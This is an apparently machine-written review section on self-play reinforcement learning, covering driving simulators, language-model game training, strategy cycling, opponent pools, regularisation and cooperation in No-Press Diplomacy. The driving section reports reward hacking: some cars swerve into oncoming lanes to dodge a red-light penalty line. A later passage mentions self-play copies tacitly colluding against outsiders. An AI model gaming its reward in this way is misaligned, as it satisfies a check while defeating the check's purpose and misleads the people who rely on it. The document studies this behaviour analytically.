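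Wu and colleagues also report that left-hand driving emerged without explicit supervision. A policy trained only on maps of US cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, compared with 0.748 for a policy whose training maps included Singapore. This is a modest form of emergence, because the policy's input describes the lanes and its reward favours driving along them in the right direction. The policy learned to follow the local lanes, which works on either side of the road.

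Both systems give the policy exact positions instead of camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) applies the approach to image input and reports that the driving skill carries over to real-world observations after the perception system is lightly adjusted.

### Reasoning practice from simple games

In SPIRAL, the language-model study described earlier, Liu and colleagues asked whether skills learned in self-play carry over to tasks that aren't games at all. After training the models on the study's three games, they gave them eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The average scores, in per cent, were:

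| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, base version | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, base version | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B, base version | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play on three-card poker alone brought the smallest Qwen model to 43.4. Liu and colleagues think the games teach general habits of reasoning. They had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, working through a problem case by case appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Calculating expected values, which is central to poker, appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions.

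The gains are large for the three base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, and only 1.4 to 2 points for the two models that had received further training. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a commercial model, the smallest Qwen base model won 18.7% of its games before self-play and 59.5% afterwards, averaged over the three training games and three new ones. The ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model won 57.6% without any self-play. Much of what self-play taught the base model may therefore be what standard training would have taught it anyway, which could explain why the models with further training gained less.

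Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random. Models trained against Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite improved for a while and then levelled off, and they gained less on the reasoning tests than models trained by self-play.

| Training step | Trained against Gemini: win rate against Gemini | Self-play: win rate against the version 16 steps earlier |
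| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

The paper interprets the rising win rate as a sign that the model was exploiting a static opponent, and the steady 50–52% as a sign of continued learning. The win rates alone don't support this, because ordinary improvement would also raise the win rate against a static opponent, and a policy that had stopped changing would score about 50% against recent versions of itself. Self-play's larger gain on tests that neither kind of training included is better evidence in its favor.

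### What the reward leaves out

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a GIGAFLOW-like system for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. On CARLA's official testing routes, their two policies scored 29 and 30, compared with GIGAFLOW's 93. Among other differences, their networks were about a tenth of the size, were trained on at most 630 years of driving instead of 9,500, and had never driven on CARLA's maps. But some of the policies' failures follow directly from the reward.

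The cars' reward penalised collisions but did not depend on right of way, so there was no penalty for passing a stop line without giving way. In 63 test scenes, one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another came from a side road with a stop line. The two copies never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scene, so the copies had learned to avoid collisions without learning right of way.

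A badly specified reward can also produce new strategies. The red-light penalty applied to a line across the lane entering the junction, so some cars avoided it by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the line. Exploiting a gap between a reward and its purpose is known as reward hacking. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and found that about 16% were reward hacking. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines a violation differently. They don't know why GIGAFLOW, whose reward appears to be very similar, ran so few red lights.

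Other weaknesses appeared only among unfamiliar drivers. When the policy overtook a car in CARLA and met oncoming traffic, it and the scripted driver both braked in time, but then neither moved. Sisask and colleagues list overreliance on other vehicles' cooperation among the likely causes of their low scores. Copies can also settle on habits that work only among themselves. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that pure self-play can produce "effective but alien driving conventions".

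Results also depend on which outside opponents are chosen. Liu, Lever and colleagues tested their soccer agents against three teams from earlier training runs. The version rated highest in a tournament among all the trained agents did worse against these three teams than another version did. The three teams also had no clear order of strength. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B 71.1% against C, and C 65.3% against A.

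## Cycling and forgetting in competitive games

The three soccer teams had no clear order of strength, and successive versions of a single policy can lack one too. Each pooled update makes the policy a little better against its current self. In some games this also makes it better against every earlier version, but in others each version can beat the one before it and still lose to a much earlier one.

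### Transitive and cyclic games

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, define two extreme cases. Let φ(v, w) be the average result when policy v plays policy w. A game is transitive if every policy has a rating f such that

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In a transitive game, each policy has a rating, and the higher-rated policy wins. If each version beats the one before it, the ratings rise and the newest version beats all the earlier ones. A game is cyclic if every policy's results average to zero over all possible opponents, so wins against some opponents come with losses against others, as in rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

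Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the two parts combine in the shape of a spinning top in games that people enjoy. Height stands for skill, and width for the number of strategies at that level that beat each other in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because there are few ways to lose to everybody, and narrow again near perfect play. It is wide in between, where many styles of similar strength counter one another.

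The middle can be extremely wide. In Go, a strategy can use its early stones to encode a number that identifies it, read the opponent's number, and then win or lose on purpose. Each player can send at least 1,000 bits this way while either player can still win. Czarnecki and colleagues conclude that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody would play like this, so the proof is little evidence of how often training runs into cycles.

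Samples of more ordinary play are better evidence. Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 players per game, mostly by varying the depth and random seed of tree-search programs. They found the spinning-top shape in games such as Connect Four and noughts and crosses. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and a cycle among the training checkpoints of an AlphaZero-style Xiangqi program.

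### A shared policy in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a shared policy plays rock with probability 0.4, and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each. Against a copy of this policy, a move's expected reward is the probability of the move it beats minus the probability of the move that beats it. Rock earns 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, paper earns 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1, and scissors earns 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors policy starts at 0.40 rock, 0.30 paper and 0.30 scissors, and each update adds η times a move's expected reward to its probability. With η = 0.1, the first update changes the policy to 0.40 rock, 0.31 paper and 0.29 scissors. Paper keeps gaining and eventually becomes common enough to make scissors profitable. Scissors later becomes common enough to make rock profitable again.

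| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Score against itself | Most an opponent can win per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.296 | 0.413 | 0.291 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 24 | 0.280 | 0.292 | 0.428 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 37 | 0.448 | 0.282 | 0.270 | 0 | 0.18 |

The policy after 12 updates beats the original by 0.012 per game, and the policy after 24 updates beats the one after 12 by 0.017. But the policy after 24 updates loses to the original by 0.014, so the network has forgotten how to handle an opponent it used to beat.

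The policy circles because each update points at right angles to the line between the policy and the equal mix. Both the policy and the equal mix score zero on average against the current copy, so moving along that line gains nothing. Very small steps therefore trace a circle, but a step of finite size follows a straight line and ends slightly outside it. By Pythagoras's theorem, each update multiplies the distance from the equal mix by √(1 + 3η²). With η = 0.1, the distance grows by about 70% per lap. With η = 0.01, a lap takes ten times as many updates, but the distance grows by only about 6%.

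Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, study larger versions of rock-paper-scissors in which both players start from the same strategy and learn by the same rule. With infinitely small learning steps, a quantity they call energy stays constant. Finite steps can raise it but never lower it, and once it is high enough, at least one move has probability zero from then on. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, had already studied a broad family of learning rules with infinitely small steps. They showed that if the game has an equilibrium that uses every move, play from almost every starting point keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it started.

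The average policy over time stays much closer to equilibrium. Over a closed lap, the changes to rock's probability add up to zero. Each change is the probability of scissors minus that of paper, multiplied by η, so scissors and paper must be equally common on average. The same argument applies to the other moves. The spiral in the table doesn't quite close, but the average of its first 37 policies is 0.334, 0.326 and 0.339, and an opponent can win only 0.013 per game against it. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the average approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T over T rounds if the step size is large. With large steps, the policy soon plays one move at a time and switches in a fixed order, staying longer each time, and this regularity makes the proof possible.

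A training run normally produces its last network, not the average strategy from training. Playing that average requires saving many checkpoints and drawing one at random before each game.

Forgetting can be worse in a real network because most policy networks produce probabilities through a softmax, which multiplies the gradient for each move by that move's current probability. A nearly abandoned move therefore returns slowly, even when it has become the best reply. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, 2019) shows that the standard softmax policy gradient can perform poorly even when the environment changes only mildly, and proposes an update that bypasses the softmax.

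### Measuring progress when the score is always zero

The self-play score cannot reveal a cycle in a symmetric zero-sum game, because a policy always averages zero against itself. If V(x, y) is the average score of policy x against policy y, swapping the players reverses its sign, so V(x, y) = −V(y, x). When both players use x, this becomes V(x, x) = −V(x, x), so V(x, x) must be zero.

Matches against a single old checkpoint are more informative, but the result depends on which checkpoint is used. In the rock-paper-scissors run, every policy in the table beats the one in the row above it, even though the policies cycle. A language model that wins slightly more than half its games against its version from 16 steps earlier, as SPIRAL's did, could also be cycling.

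A table of results between many checkpoints can reveal a cycle. *ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of simulated badminton, uses 200 rallies to compare each pair of policies. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but not always. With 200 rallies, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so an earlier checkpoint's narrow win over a later one may be due to chance.

Even a large tournament measures strength only against its participants. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares training recipes for a card game with hidden information. One recipe ranked first on all three measures against outside opponents, including language models, but its average rank was 17.7 out of 20 when the trained agents played each other.

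Exploitability avoids the choice of opponents by looking for the worst one. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it as

expl(π) = ½ [ max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′) ]

where J is the first player's expected reward. The maximum is over every policy π₁′ that the first player could use against π₂, and the minimum is over every policy π₂′ that the second could use against π₁. For a shared policy in a symmetric game, this reduces to the most that any opponent can win, as in the last column of the rock-paper-scissors table. It is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

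Calculating exactly how much an opponent can win against a policy requires covering the whole game. Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that do this in under two minutes for five games, each with between 6 and 27 million situations that the players can tell apart. For larger games, researchers freeze the policy and train a new opponent against it. The amount this opponent wins is only a lower limit, because a better-trained opponent might win more.

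### Past opponents and populations

The simplest remedy for forgetting is to keep old opponents in the training. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) describes one version:

1. Save checkpoints of the policy during training.
2. At the start of each game, choose the latest checkpoint with probability p, or otherwise draw an earlier one, each with equal probability.
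3. Keep this opponent frozen while the learner plays against it.

A larger p concentrates training on the current level of play but protects less against forgetting. In rock-paper-scissors, a pool of past policies that spans a full cycle plays the three moves about equally often on average. No move then does much better than another against the pool, so training pushes the policy around the cycle less strongly.

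The idea comes from fictitious play, in which each new policy is a best response to the average of all earlier ones. In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of this average goes to zero. The guarantee doesn't cover the newest policy, which may still play the same move every time.

Old opponents also cost training time. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that if the chance of winning depends on the rating difference, as in chess ratings, a much weaker opponent provides almost no gradient. Prioritised sampling tries to avoid this waste. As *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes it, the learner A meets checkpoint B with probability

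f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C])

where the sum runs over all checkpoints C in the pool. If f decreases as the win rate rises, opponents that still beat the learner appear more often.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether past opponents help. In ShuttleArena, progress seemed to level off later when opponents were drawn from a wider range. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, an agent that played only its current self scored 90.1%, 64.8% and 43.5% on three tests, while one that played earlier checkpoints scored 88.7%, 61.6% and 40.6%. The paper explains that old checkpoints make mistakes the learner already knows how to punish. Big 2 may also have only a small cyclic part, at least at this level of play, so there was little forgetting to prevent. Language agents showed a similar pattern in *Enhancing Language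 Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025), where self-play worked better than the other choices of opponent.

Alpha-Kitten's experiments suggest that a pool of the learner's own checkpoints can be too narrow. The recipe that did best against outside opponents reserved a minimum share of training games for fixed opponents that were not checkpoints, and these opponents made up more than half of the games throughout training. The same pool without this minimum did worse against language models than every other recipe.

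Population methods calculate which mixture of opponents to train against. In policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the program plays all the policies in the population against each other and finds a Nash equilibrium of the resulting payoff table. It then trains a new policy against that equilibrium mixture, adds it to the population and repeats. Balduzzi and colleagues found that PSRO greatly outperformed self-play in two highly cyclic games about allocating resources.

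Czarnecki and colleagues tested how large a population has to be to avoid cycling. They repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, which depended on the game, almost all runs reached the strongest strategies. In an artificial game that is purely cyclic, no population was large enough, while in a purely transitive one, a population of one was enough. Plain self-play may work so well in some games because tree search or imitation of people can start a program at a high level of skill, where there are fewer cycles left to cover.

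### Pulling the policy towards a reference

Regularisation changes the update itself. A common form is an entropy bonus, which rewards random play. Another penalises the policy for departing from a reference policy. In the rock-paper-scissors example, suppose each update also moves the policy 2% of the way back to the equal mix. With η = 0.1, the distance from the equal mix changes by a factor of √(0.98² + 0.03) ≈ 0.995 per update instead of 1.015, so the policy spirals towards the equal mix.

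To stop the cycle, the regulariser's pull on the policy has to act anew at every update. Mertikopoulos and colleagues found that cycling persists whichever regulariser the learner uses, but their learner weighs a single penalty against the sum of all past payoffs, as in the unmodified rock-paper-scissors updates. That penalty only determines how strongly each payoff moves the policy.

Magnetic mirror descent, one of the methods that Rudolph and colleagues tested, does this by choosing the next policy to maximise

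E[q(a)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

Here q(a) is the value of an action, and KL measures how far one policy is from another. The second term pulls the new policy towards the reference ρ, and the third keeps it close to the current policy, πₜ. Rudolph and colleagues noticed that standard policy-gradient methods such as PPO have counterparts to all three terms, and suspected that earlier comparisons had used too little entropy.

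Researchers trained seven algorithms on five games in which players cannot see each other's moves or dice. They tried 50 settings for each algorithm and game, then reran the best five settings with new random seeds, for a total of 7,000 runs. PPO, a PPO variant and magnetic mirror descent performed best, with roughly equal results. PSRO and a neural version of fictitious play did not outperform them, and PSRO was mostly far behind. The result supports self-play only with enough regularisation. The comparison was limited to 10 million training steps, one version of each rival method and five games, four of which are much alike.

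Later work builds on this result. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) uses one shared network for both players and pulls it towards either a uniform policy or a moving average of its own past weights. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the usual way of estimating advantages in such games. Its alternative reached exploitability more than 15% lower than tuned policy-gradient methods.

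With a fixed reference, the policy settles somewhere between the reference and an equilibrium, unless the reference is itself an equilibrium, as it is in rock-paper-scissors. One solution is to gradually weaken the pull toward the reference, and another is to move the reference. In *GARIP*, Savcı (2026) compared fixed and moving references in board games, with one network playing both colours. The table gives the win rate of a newly trained opponent against each frozen policy, so lower is better.

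| Game | Plain self-play | Past opponents only | Fixed reference | Periodic snapshot as reference | Running average as reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connect Four | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Othello | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Animal Shogi | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Hex | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Moving references helped greatly in Connect Four and Othello. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess, plain self-play improved steadily and won 59% of its games against the running-average version, so regularisation made the policy weaker. Savcı concludes that a moving reference helps where plain self-play cycles. But the board-game evidence for cycling is indirect. Plain self-play stayed easy to exploit throughout training in Connect Four and Othello, which could also mean that it learned slowly. Savcı gives a similar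 explanation for Hex, where no method learned to play robustly.

A moving reference can also fall too far behind. In a zero-sum version of the Coin Game, no runs collapsed into exploitable play when the snapshot was reset every 100 updates, but 55% did when it was reset every 800.

### When self-play stalls

A policy can also stop changing before it plays well. This happened to the negotiation model of Wang and colleagues when its advantages vanished. Its training reward had risen before then, probably because the reward also covered correct formatting, since wins and losses cancel out.

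Their remedy, dual-scale evolutionary policy training, first has to distinguish a stall from healthy learning. Wang and colleagues keep two running averages of each seat's results, one fast and one slow. While results are changing, the averages differ, and when results settle, they meet. The program also calculates match entropy H, which is 1 when wins, draws and losses are equally common and 0 when every game has the same outcome. It combines the two signals into

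λ = [1 − tanh(|b_fast − b_slow|)] × √(1 − H)

which approaches 1 only when results are both steady and uniform. If 95% of games are draws, the rest split evenly between wins and losses, and the two averages agree, H is 0.21 and λ is 0.89.

The program then mixes the slow average with a second baseline, which has weight λ. For the usual outcome, the second baseline is the highest value the fast average has ever reached, and for other outcomes it is the lowest. Suppose the highest is +0.5, the lowest is −0.5, and the slow average is zero. A draw now has an advantage of about −0.44, a rare win +1.44 and a rare loss −0.56. The update therefore discourages draws almost as strongly as losses, and the copies try something else.

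Wang and colleagues tested 4-billion-parameter models on the games used in training and on harder variants. The table compares their method's win rates with those of the best of four other training methods.

| Game | Best other method | Dual-scale method | Best other, harder variant | Dual-scale, harder variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tricking the opponent into saying a secret word | 45.9% | 56.7% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
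| Negotiating over resources | 20.7% | 32.4% | 14.5% | 15.4% |
| Splitting a sum of money | 27.9% | 34.1% | 28.0% | 30.5% |

The method clearly helped in the original games, where the trained model played against commercial models rather than copies of itself. Its lead shrank to 2.5 percentage points or less on the harder variants, so most of the extra skill seems specific to the training games.

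## Diplomacy: cooperation learned from people, then weakened by self-play

Diplomacy, unlike chess or rock-paper-scissors, makes rivals help one another while they compete. DipNet first learned by imitating human players, and it picked up some of their habit of supporting rivals. After further training by self-play with one shared policy, it gave a slightly larger share of its support to rivals, but much less of that support made a difference.

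### The rules

Each of the seven players controls one European power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 locations, 34 of which are supply centres. Each power starts with three or four centres and one unit for each, and can build more units as it captures more centres. A player who controls 18 centres, a majority, wins outright. Otherwise the surviving players can agree to a draw.

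Each turn, all players secretly write orders for all their units, then reveal them at the same time. The orders determine the outcome, without dice. All units are equally strong, and each province can hold only one. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, or support another unit by adding its strength to that unit's move or defence.

Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, illustrate how support works with a fight over Burgundy. France orders a unit from Paris to Burgundy, and Germany orders one there from Munich. The two are equally strong, so neither gets in. If a French unit in Marseilles supports the move from Paris, France has a strength of two against one and takes the province. But if Italy attacks Marseilles in the same turn, it cuts the support, and the units in Paris and Munich stay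 where they were. Germany needed Italy's help to keep France out.

A unit can also support a unit of another power, which is called cross-power support. An English army in Belgium, which borders Burgundy, could support either the French move or the German one. England would use that army's turn and capture nothing. The support must also match the other player's order, so if England supports a French move to Burgundy and France sends its army elsewhere, the support is wasted. In the standard game, players can coordinate these orders by talking between turns. DipNet plays the No-Press version, which forbids communication, so England has to guess France's order from the position and earlier turns.

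Support orders in Diplomacy are hard to learn by trial and error. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* that a support often has no effect unless it coincides with exactly the right other orders. A player can control up to 17 units with an average of 26 valid orders each, which often gives more than 10²⁰ possible combinations in one turn.

The final result in Diplomacy is zero-sum across all seven players, so seven copies of a policy cannot all do better by cooperating more, whereas two copies can in the prisoner's dilemma. But two neighbours who support each other can both grow at the expense of the other five, which makes the game mixed-motive between any two players.

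The seats in Diplomacy are not quite equal. In the human games that Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) collected for *No Press Diplomacy*, the paper that introduced DipNet, most games ended in draws, but Turkey won about 7% of the time and Italy less than 4%.

### From imitation to self-play

DipNet first learned to predict the orders in about 150,000 human games. The network represents each province using information about it and its neighbours, then produces orders one unit at a time, so that later orders can fit earlier ones. Its input includes the orders from the last movement phase, which give some indication of which powers are on good terms.

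Players could exchange messages in most of these games. Anthony and colleagues, who later used the same collection, counted only about a quarter of the games as No-Press. Many of the supports DipNet learned to imitate may therefore have come from agreements that were not in its training data. Even so, the imitation policy easily beat earlier Diplomacy programs, which followed hand-written rules.

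Paquette and colleagues then put this policy in all seven seats and trained it with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method. They describe the set-up as "same model for all powers, with shared updates", which makes each step a pooled update. The run lasted about 20,000 updates. Leaving out the discount, the advantage of an action at step t was

Aₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₜ₊₁₄ + V(sₜ₊₁₅) − V(sₜ)

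The formula adds up the next 15 rewards, adds the critic V's prediction of the rest from the position s reached by then, and subtracts the critic's prediction at the start. The reward was the average of two parts, one for supply centres gained or lost along the way and one for the final result. The critic had already been trained on human games.

### Counting support between rivals

The copies' average result is fixed, so it cannot show how well they cooperate. Paquette and colleagues counted support orders instead, and calculated two ratios:

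cross-power support ratio = cross-power supports / all supports

effective ratio = effective cross-power supports / cross-power supports

A cross-power support is effective if it changes whether the move or defence succeeds. England's support for the French move to Burgundy is effective if a single German unit moves there too. If nobody contests Burgundy, the French army gets in anyway, so the support is ineffective.

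The two ratios moved in opposite directions during self-play. Their product is the share of all supports that were both cross-power and effective, which is the best single measure of how often the copies gave each other help that mattered.

| | Imitation policy | After self-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-power supports, as a share of all supports | 7.4% | 9.1% |
| Effective ones, as a share of cross-power supports | 10.2% | 5.3% |
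| Effective cross-power supports, as a share of all supports | 0.75% | 0.48% |

Out of every 10,000 supports, those that made a difference to another power fell 36%, from about 75 to 48, while those that went to another power without making a difference rose from about 665 to 862. A reader who saw only the first row would conclude that self-play had made the policy more cooperative.

These are shares of all supports, not counts per game, so the policy could have helped rivals as often as before if it gave many more supports overall after self-play. The total would have to rise by 57% to offset the fall in share, which seems a lot for a policy that started out as a copy of human play.

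A more serious problem is that an ineffective support can still be useful. A NeurIPS reviewer of *No-Press Diplomacy* (2019) pointed out that human players who can't talk sometimes support a move that is certain to succeed, to show that they want an alliance. Such signals lower the effective ratio even though they are a form of cooperation. The reviewer asked whether the imitation policy recognises them, whether self-play changes that, and whether anyone could design a way to measure it.

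Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a later agent, Diplodocus, by self-play tied to a model of human play (*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, 2022). The expert player Markus Zijlstra recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that Diplodocus used moves with no tactical purpose to signal cooperation. DipNet's extra ineffective supports could have been signals too. But a signal is only worth sending if it leads to real help later, and the share of supports that provided real help fell.

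### Playing strength before and after

Paquette and colleagues rated the agents with TrueSkill, a system that estimates skill from match results. The imitation policy scored 28.1 and the self-play policy 27.4. With TrueSkill's default settings, a gap this small means the higher-rated agent finishes ahead of the other in about 55% of games.

In other matches, one agent faced six copies of another. If all seven players were equally good, each would win at most one game in seven, or 14.3%. A single self-play agent won 14.0% of its games against six imitators, about as many as another imitator would have won in its place. A single imitator won only 6.2% against six self-play agents.

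Anthony and colleagues repeated these matches and added three agents of their own, which also learned by self-play but used best responses instead of policy gradients. To choose a player's orders during training, their program does the following:

1. It samples 16 candidate sets of orders for that player.
2. It samples two sets of orders for the six other players from the policy that the player is to respond to.
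3. It works out the position that follows from each combination, and a value network estimates the player's prospects there.
4. It picks the candidate with the best average estimate.

The policy network then learns to imitate these picks. The three versions differ mainly in which past policies they respond to and whether they average over earlier responses. In the table, an agent scores 1 point for a win, and the survivors split 1 point equally if the game runs out of time. The margin of error is about half a percentage point.

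| Single agent | Among six DipNet imitators | Among six DipNet self-play agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DipNet, imitation | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| DipNet, self-play | 15.1% | 14.2% |
| Average of best responses so far | 26.4% | 28.0% |
| Best response to the latest policy | 20.7% | 30.5% |
| Best response to past checkpoints | 19.4% | 32.5% |

The first two rows confirm the original results. They look a little like the prisoner's dilemma, where a lone cooperator among defectors earns less than the defectors do. But a lone defector among cooperators should do very well in that game, and DipNet's self-play policy gained less than one percentage point among imitators. If self-play taught the policy to exploit cooperative players, it gained little from doing so.

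Another NeurIPS referee suggested a different reason for the imitator's poor results. In games with several players, an agent that trains against itself often learns to collude with its own copies without explicit agreement, which hurts a lone outsider. The 6.2% might therefore reflect how well the six copies play together, even if each is no better than an imitator.

The last three rows suggest that any such teamwork did little to protect the copies from opponents in general. All three best-response agents scored higher among the self-play agents than among the imitators, and the strongest scored 32.5% rather than 19.4%. Self-play made a group of DipNets harder for an imitator to beat but easier for stronger players to beat, which a single skill rating would not show.

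### What could explain the fall in effective support

Paquette and colleagues' explanation is that naive policy gradients fail to learn cooperative strategies. This is plausible because the pooled update credits each order only with the rewards of the seat that issued it. If France captures a centre with England's help, the reward reinforces the French attack but not the English support. England's support becomes more likely only if it benefits England, for instance by weakening a common enemy or because France returns the favour. France can return favours because the network's input includes the previous movement orders, and the advantage covers 15 steps of reward, so it can include England's later gain. But the update can reinforce support through this gain only if the copies already return favours fairly often.

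This explains the decline in effective supports better than the rise in ineffective ones. Ineffective supports may increase because the update hardly discourages them. When a unit has no better order available, supporting a neighbour's move that would succeed anyway does no harm, so the number of such orders can drift.

Other features of the training could have produced the same numbers. Twenty thousand updates may be too few to learn cooperation in a game with so many possible orders. At the start, fewer than 1% of supports were effective cross-power supports, so the updates had few examples to reinforce. Useful actions can be extremely rare. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a position in a two-player version of the game where France is doing well unless Austria finds one of only two replies, which random sampling would do about once in a million tries. Early self-play might therefore disrupt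 the pattern of support learned from people well before it can develop a new one.

Anthony and colleagues' attempt to reproduce the A2C training gives some evidence against this. Starting from their own imitation policy, they trained a single learner network on self-play games. Its win rate against six imitators rose for about 3 million steps of experience, then gradually fell as training continued. They didn't measure support in this run, so cooperation might still have recovered later.

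DipNet rewarded a power for capturing centres but never for helping another power capture one, which may have favoured quick gains over alliances. Anthony and colleagues did not reward captures during play in their run, and their policy still got worse after its peak. So rewards for captures cannot be the only reason A2C struggles in Diplomacy, though they may still have affected how DipNet used support.

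The critic is another possible cause. It had learned from human games, so it may have misjudged how promising a position was when the players were seven copies of a network. Anthony and colleagues suspected that their own human-trained value function had this problem.

Chance could also have contributed. If supports were independent, about 230 cross-power supports per policy would be enough to distinguish an effective share of 10.2% from one of 5.3% at the 95% confidence level. Supports within one game are not independent, so more are needed, but a few hundred games should provide far more than enough. Chance differences between training runs are harder to rule out. Another run with a different random seed might have ended with a different style of play, and counting more games from the same network cannot show how much style varies between runs.

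No experiment has separated these explanations by changing one feature of the training and keeping the rest the same. One such experiment would train a single DipNet seat against six frozen imitators, with the same reward and critic, and count its supports at regular checkpoints. If the effective share of those supports fell just as far, the cause could not be all seven seats changing together. Repeating the original training with a critic trained on games between copies would test whether the value function is the cause.

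### Support among best-response agents

Anthony and colleagues also examined how their agents treated other powers in the first ten game years of 1,000 self-play games per network. Best responses optimize for individual reward, as A2C does. If this always reduced cooperation, all kinds of cross-power support should have become rarer.

The best-response agents supported other powers' holding units much less often but supported their moves much more often. The A2C agent in the comparison gave both kinds of support less often, and a higher proportion of its supports succeeded.

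At first sight, the A2C result contradicts Paquette and colleagues, who found more cross-power support after self-play and a lower effective share. But the two studies measure different things:

| | Paquette and colleagues | Anthony and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How common cross-power support is | Share of all supports | Share of all actions |
| What counts as a good support | It changed the outcome | The other power gave the matching order |

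Both sets of results could be true of the same agent. Suppose a policy gives 200 supports per 1,000 orders before self-play and 150 afterwards. If cross-power supports rise from 7.4% to 9.1% of all supports, as they did for DipNet, they still fall from 14.8 to 13.7 per 1,000 orders. The measures of support quality can also give different results. A copy that has become good at predicting its neighbours will more often support a move that they actually make, which Anthony and colleagues count as a success. But if the move would have worked anyway, Paquette and colleagues count the support as ineffective.

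Support is only one sign of an alliance, so Anthony and colleagues also measured how often neighbours left each other alone. They count it as an intrusion when, for example, one power orders a move into a province where another has a unit, or into a supply centre that another owns. The peace proportion is the share of cases in which two powers close enough to intrude on each other did not do so. The peace correlation measures how strongly conflict between two powers in one movement phase predicts conflict between them in the next. It is high when both peace and conflict tend to persist.

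The best-response agents had a lower peace proportion but about the same peace correlation, so they fought more, but their relationships lasted about as well as before. In the A2C agent, both measures fell significantly. Its neighbours fought more often, and who was fighting whom changed more between turns. The fall in both measures is better evidence of weaker alliances than either count of supports, because it doesn't depend on whether a given support was necessary.

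The comparison makes it less likely that individual reward alone explains DipNet's result. A best-response agent compares whole sets of orders before choosing one, so it can find support orders that benefit it immediately, such as helping a neighbour attack a shared rival. A2C can reinforce such an order only after sampling it in play, and must then separate its effect from 15 steps of other players' moves. Supporting a neighbour's defence usually benefits the supporter more slowly, if at all, and the best-response agents also gave less of that support.

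## Why individual reward wears cooperation away, and when it does not

Supporting a neighbour often benefited a DipNet copy only if the neighbour later returned the favour. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the simplest game with this property. Cooperation can be in each player's own interest in this game, yet policies trained on their own rewards usually end up defecting.

### When cooperation pays in the repeated game

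Each round has the same payoffs as before. Both players get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A reward one round later counts γ times as much as a reward now, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the other player uses tit-for-tat and cooperates in the first round.

| Plan against tit-for-tat | Rewards | Beats constant cooperation if |
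| --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3 … | – |
| Defect once, then cooperate | 5, 0, 3, 3 … | γ < 2/3 |
| Defect every other round | 5, 0, 5, 0 … | γ < 2/3 |
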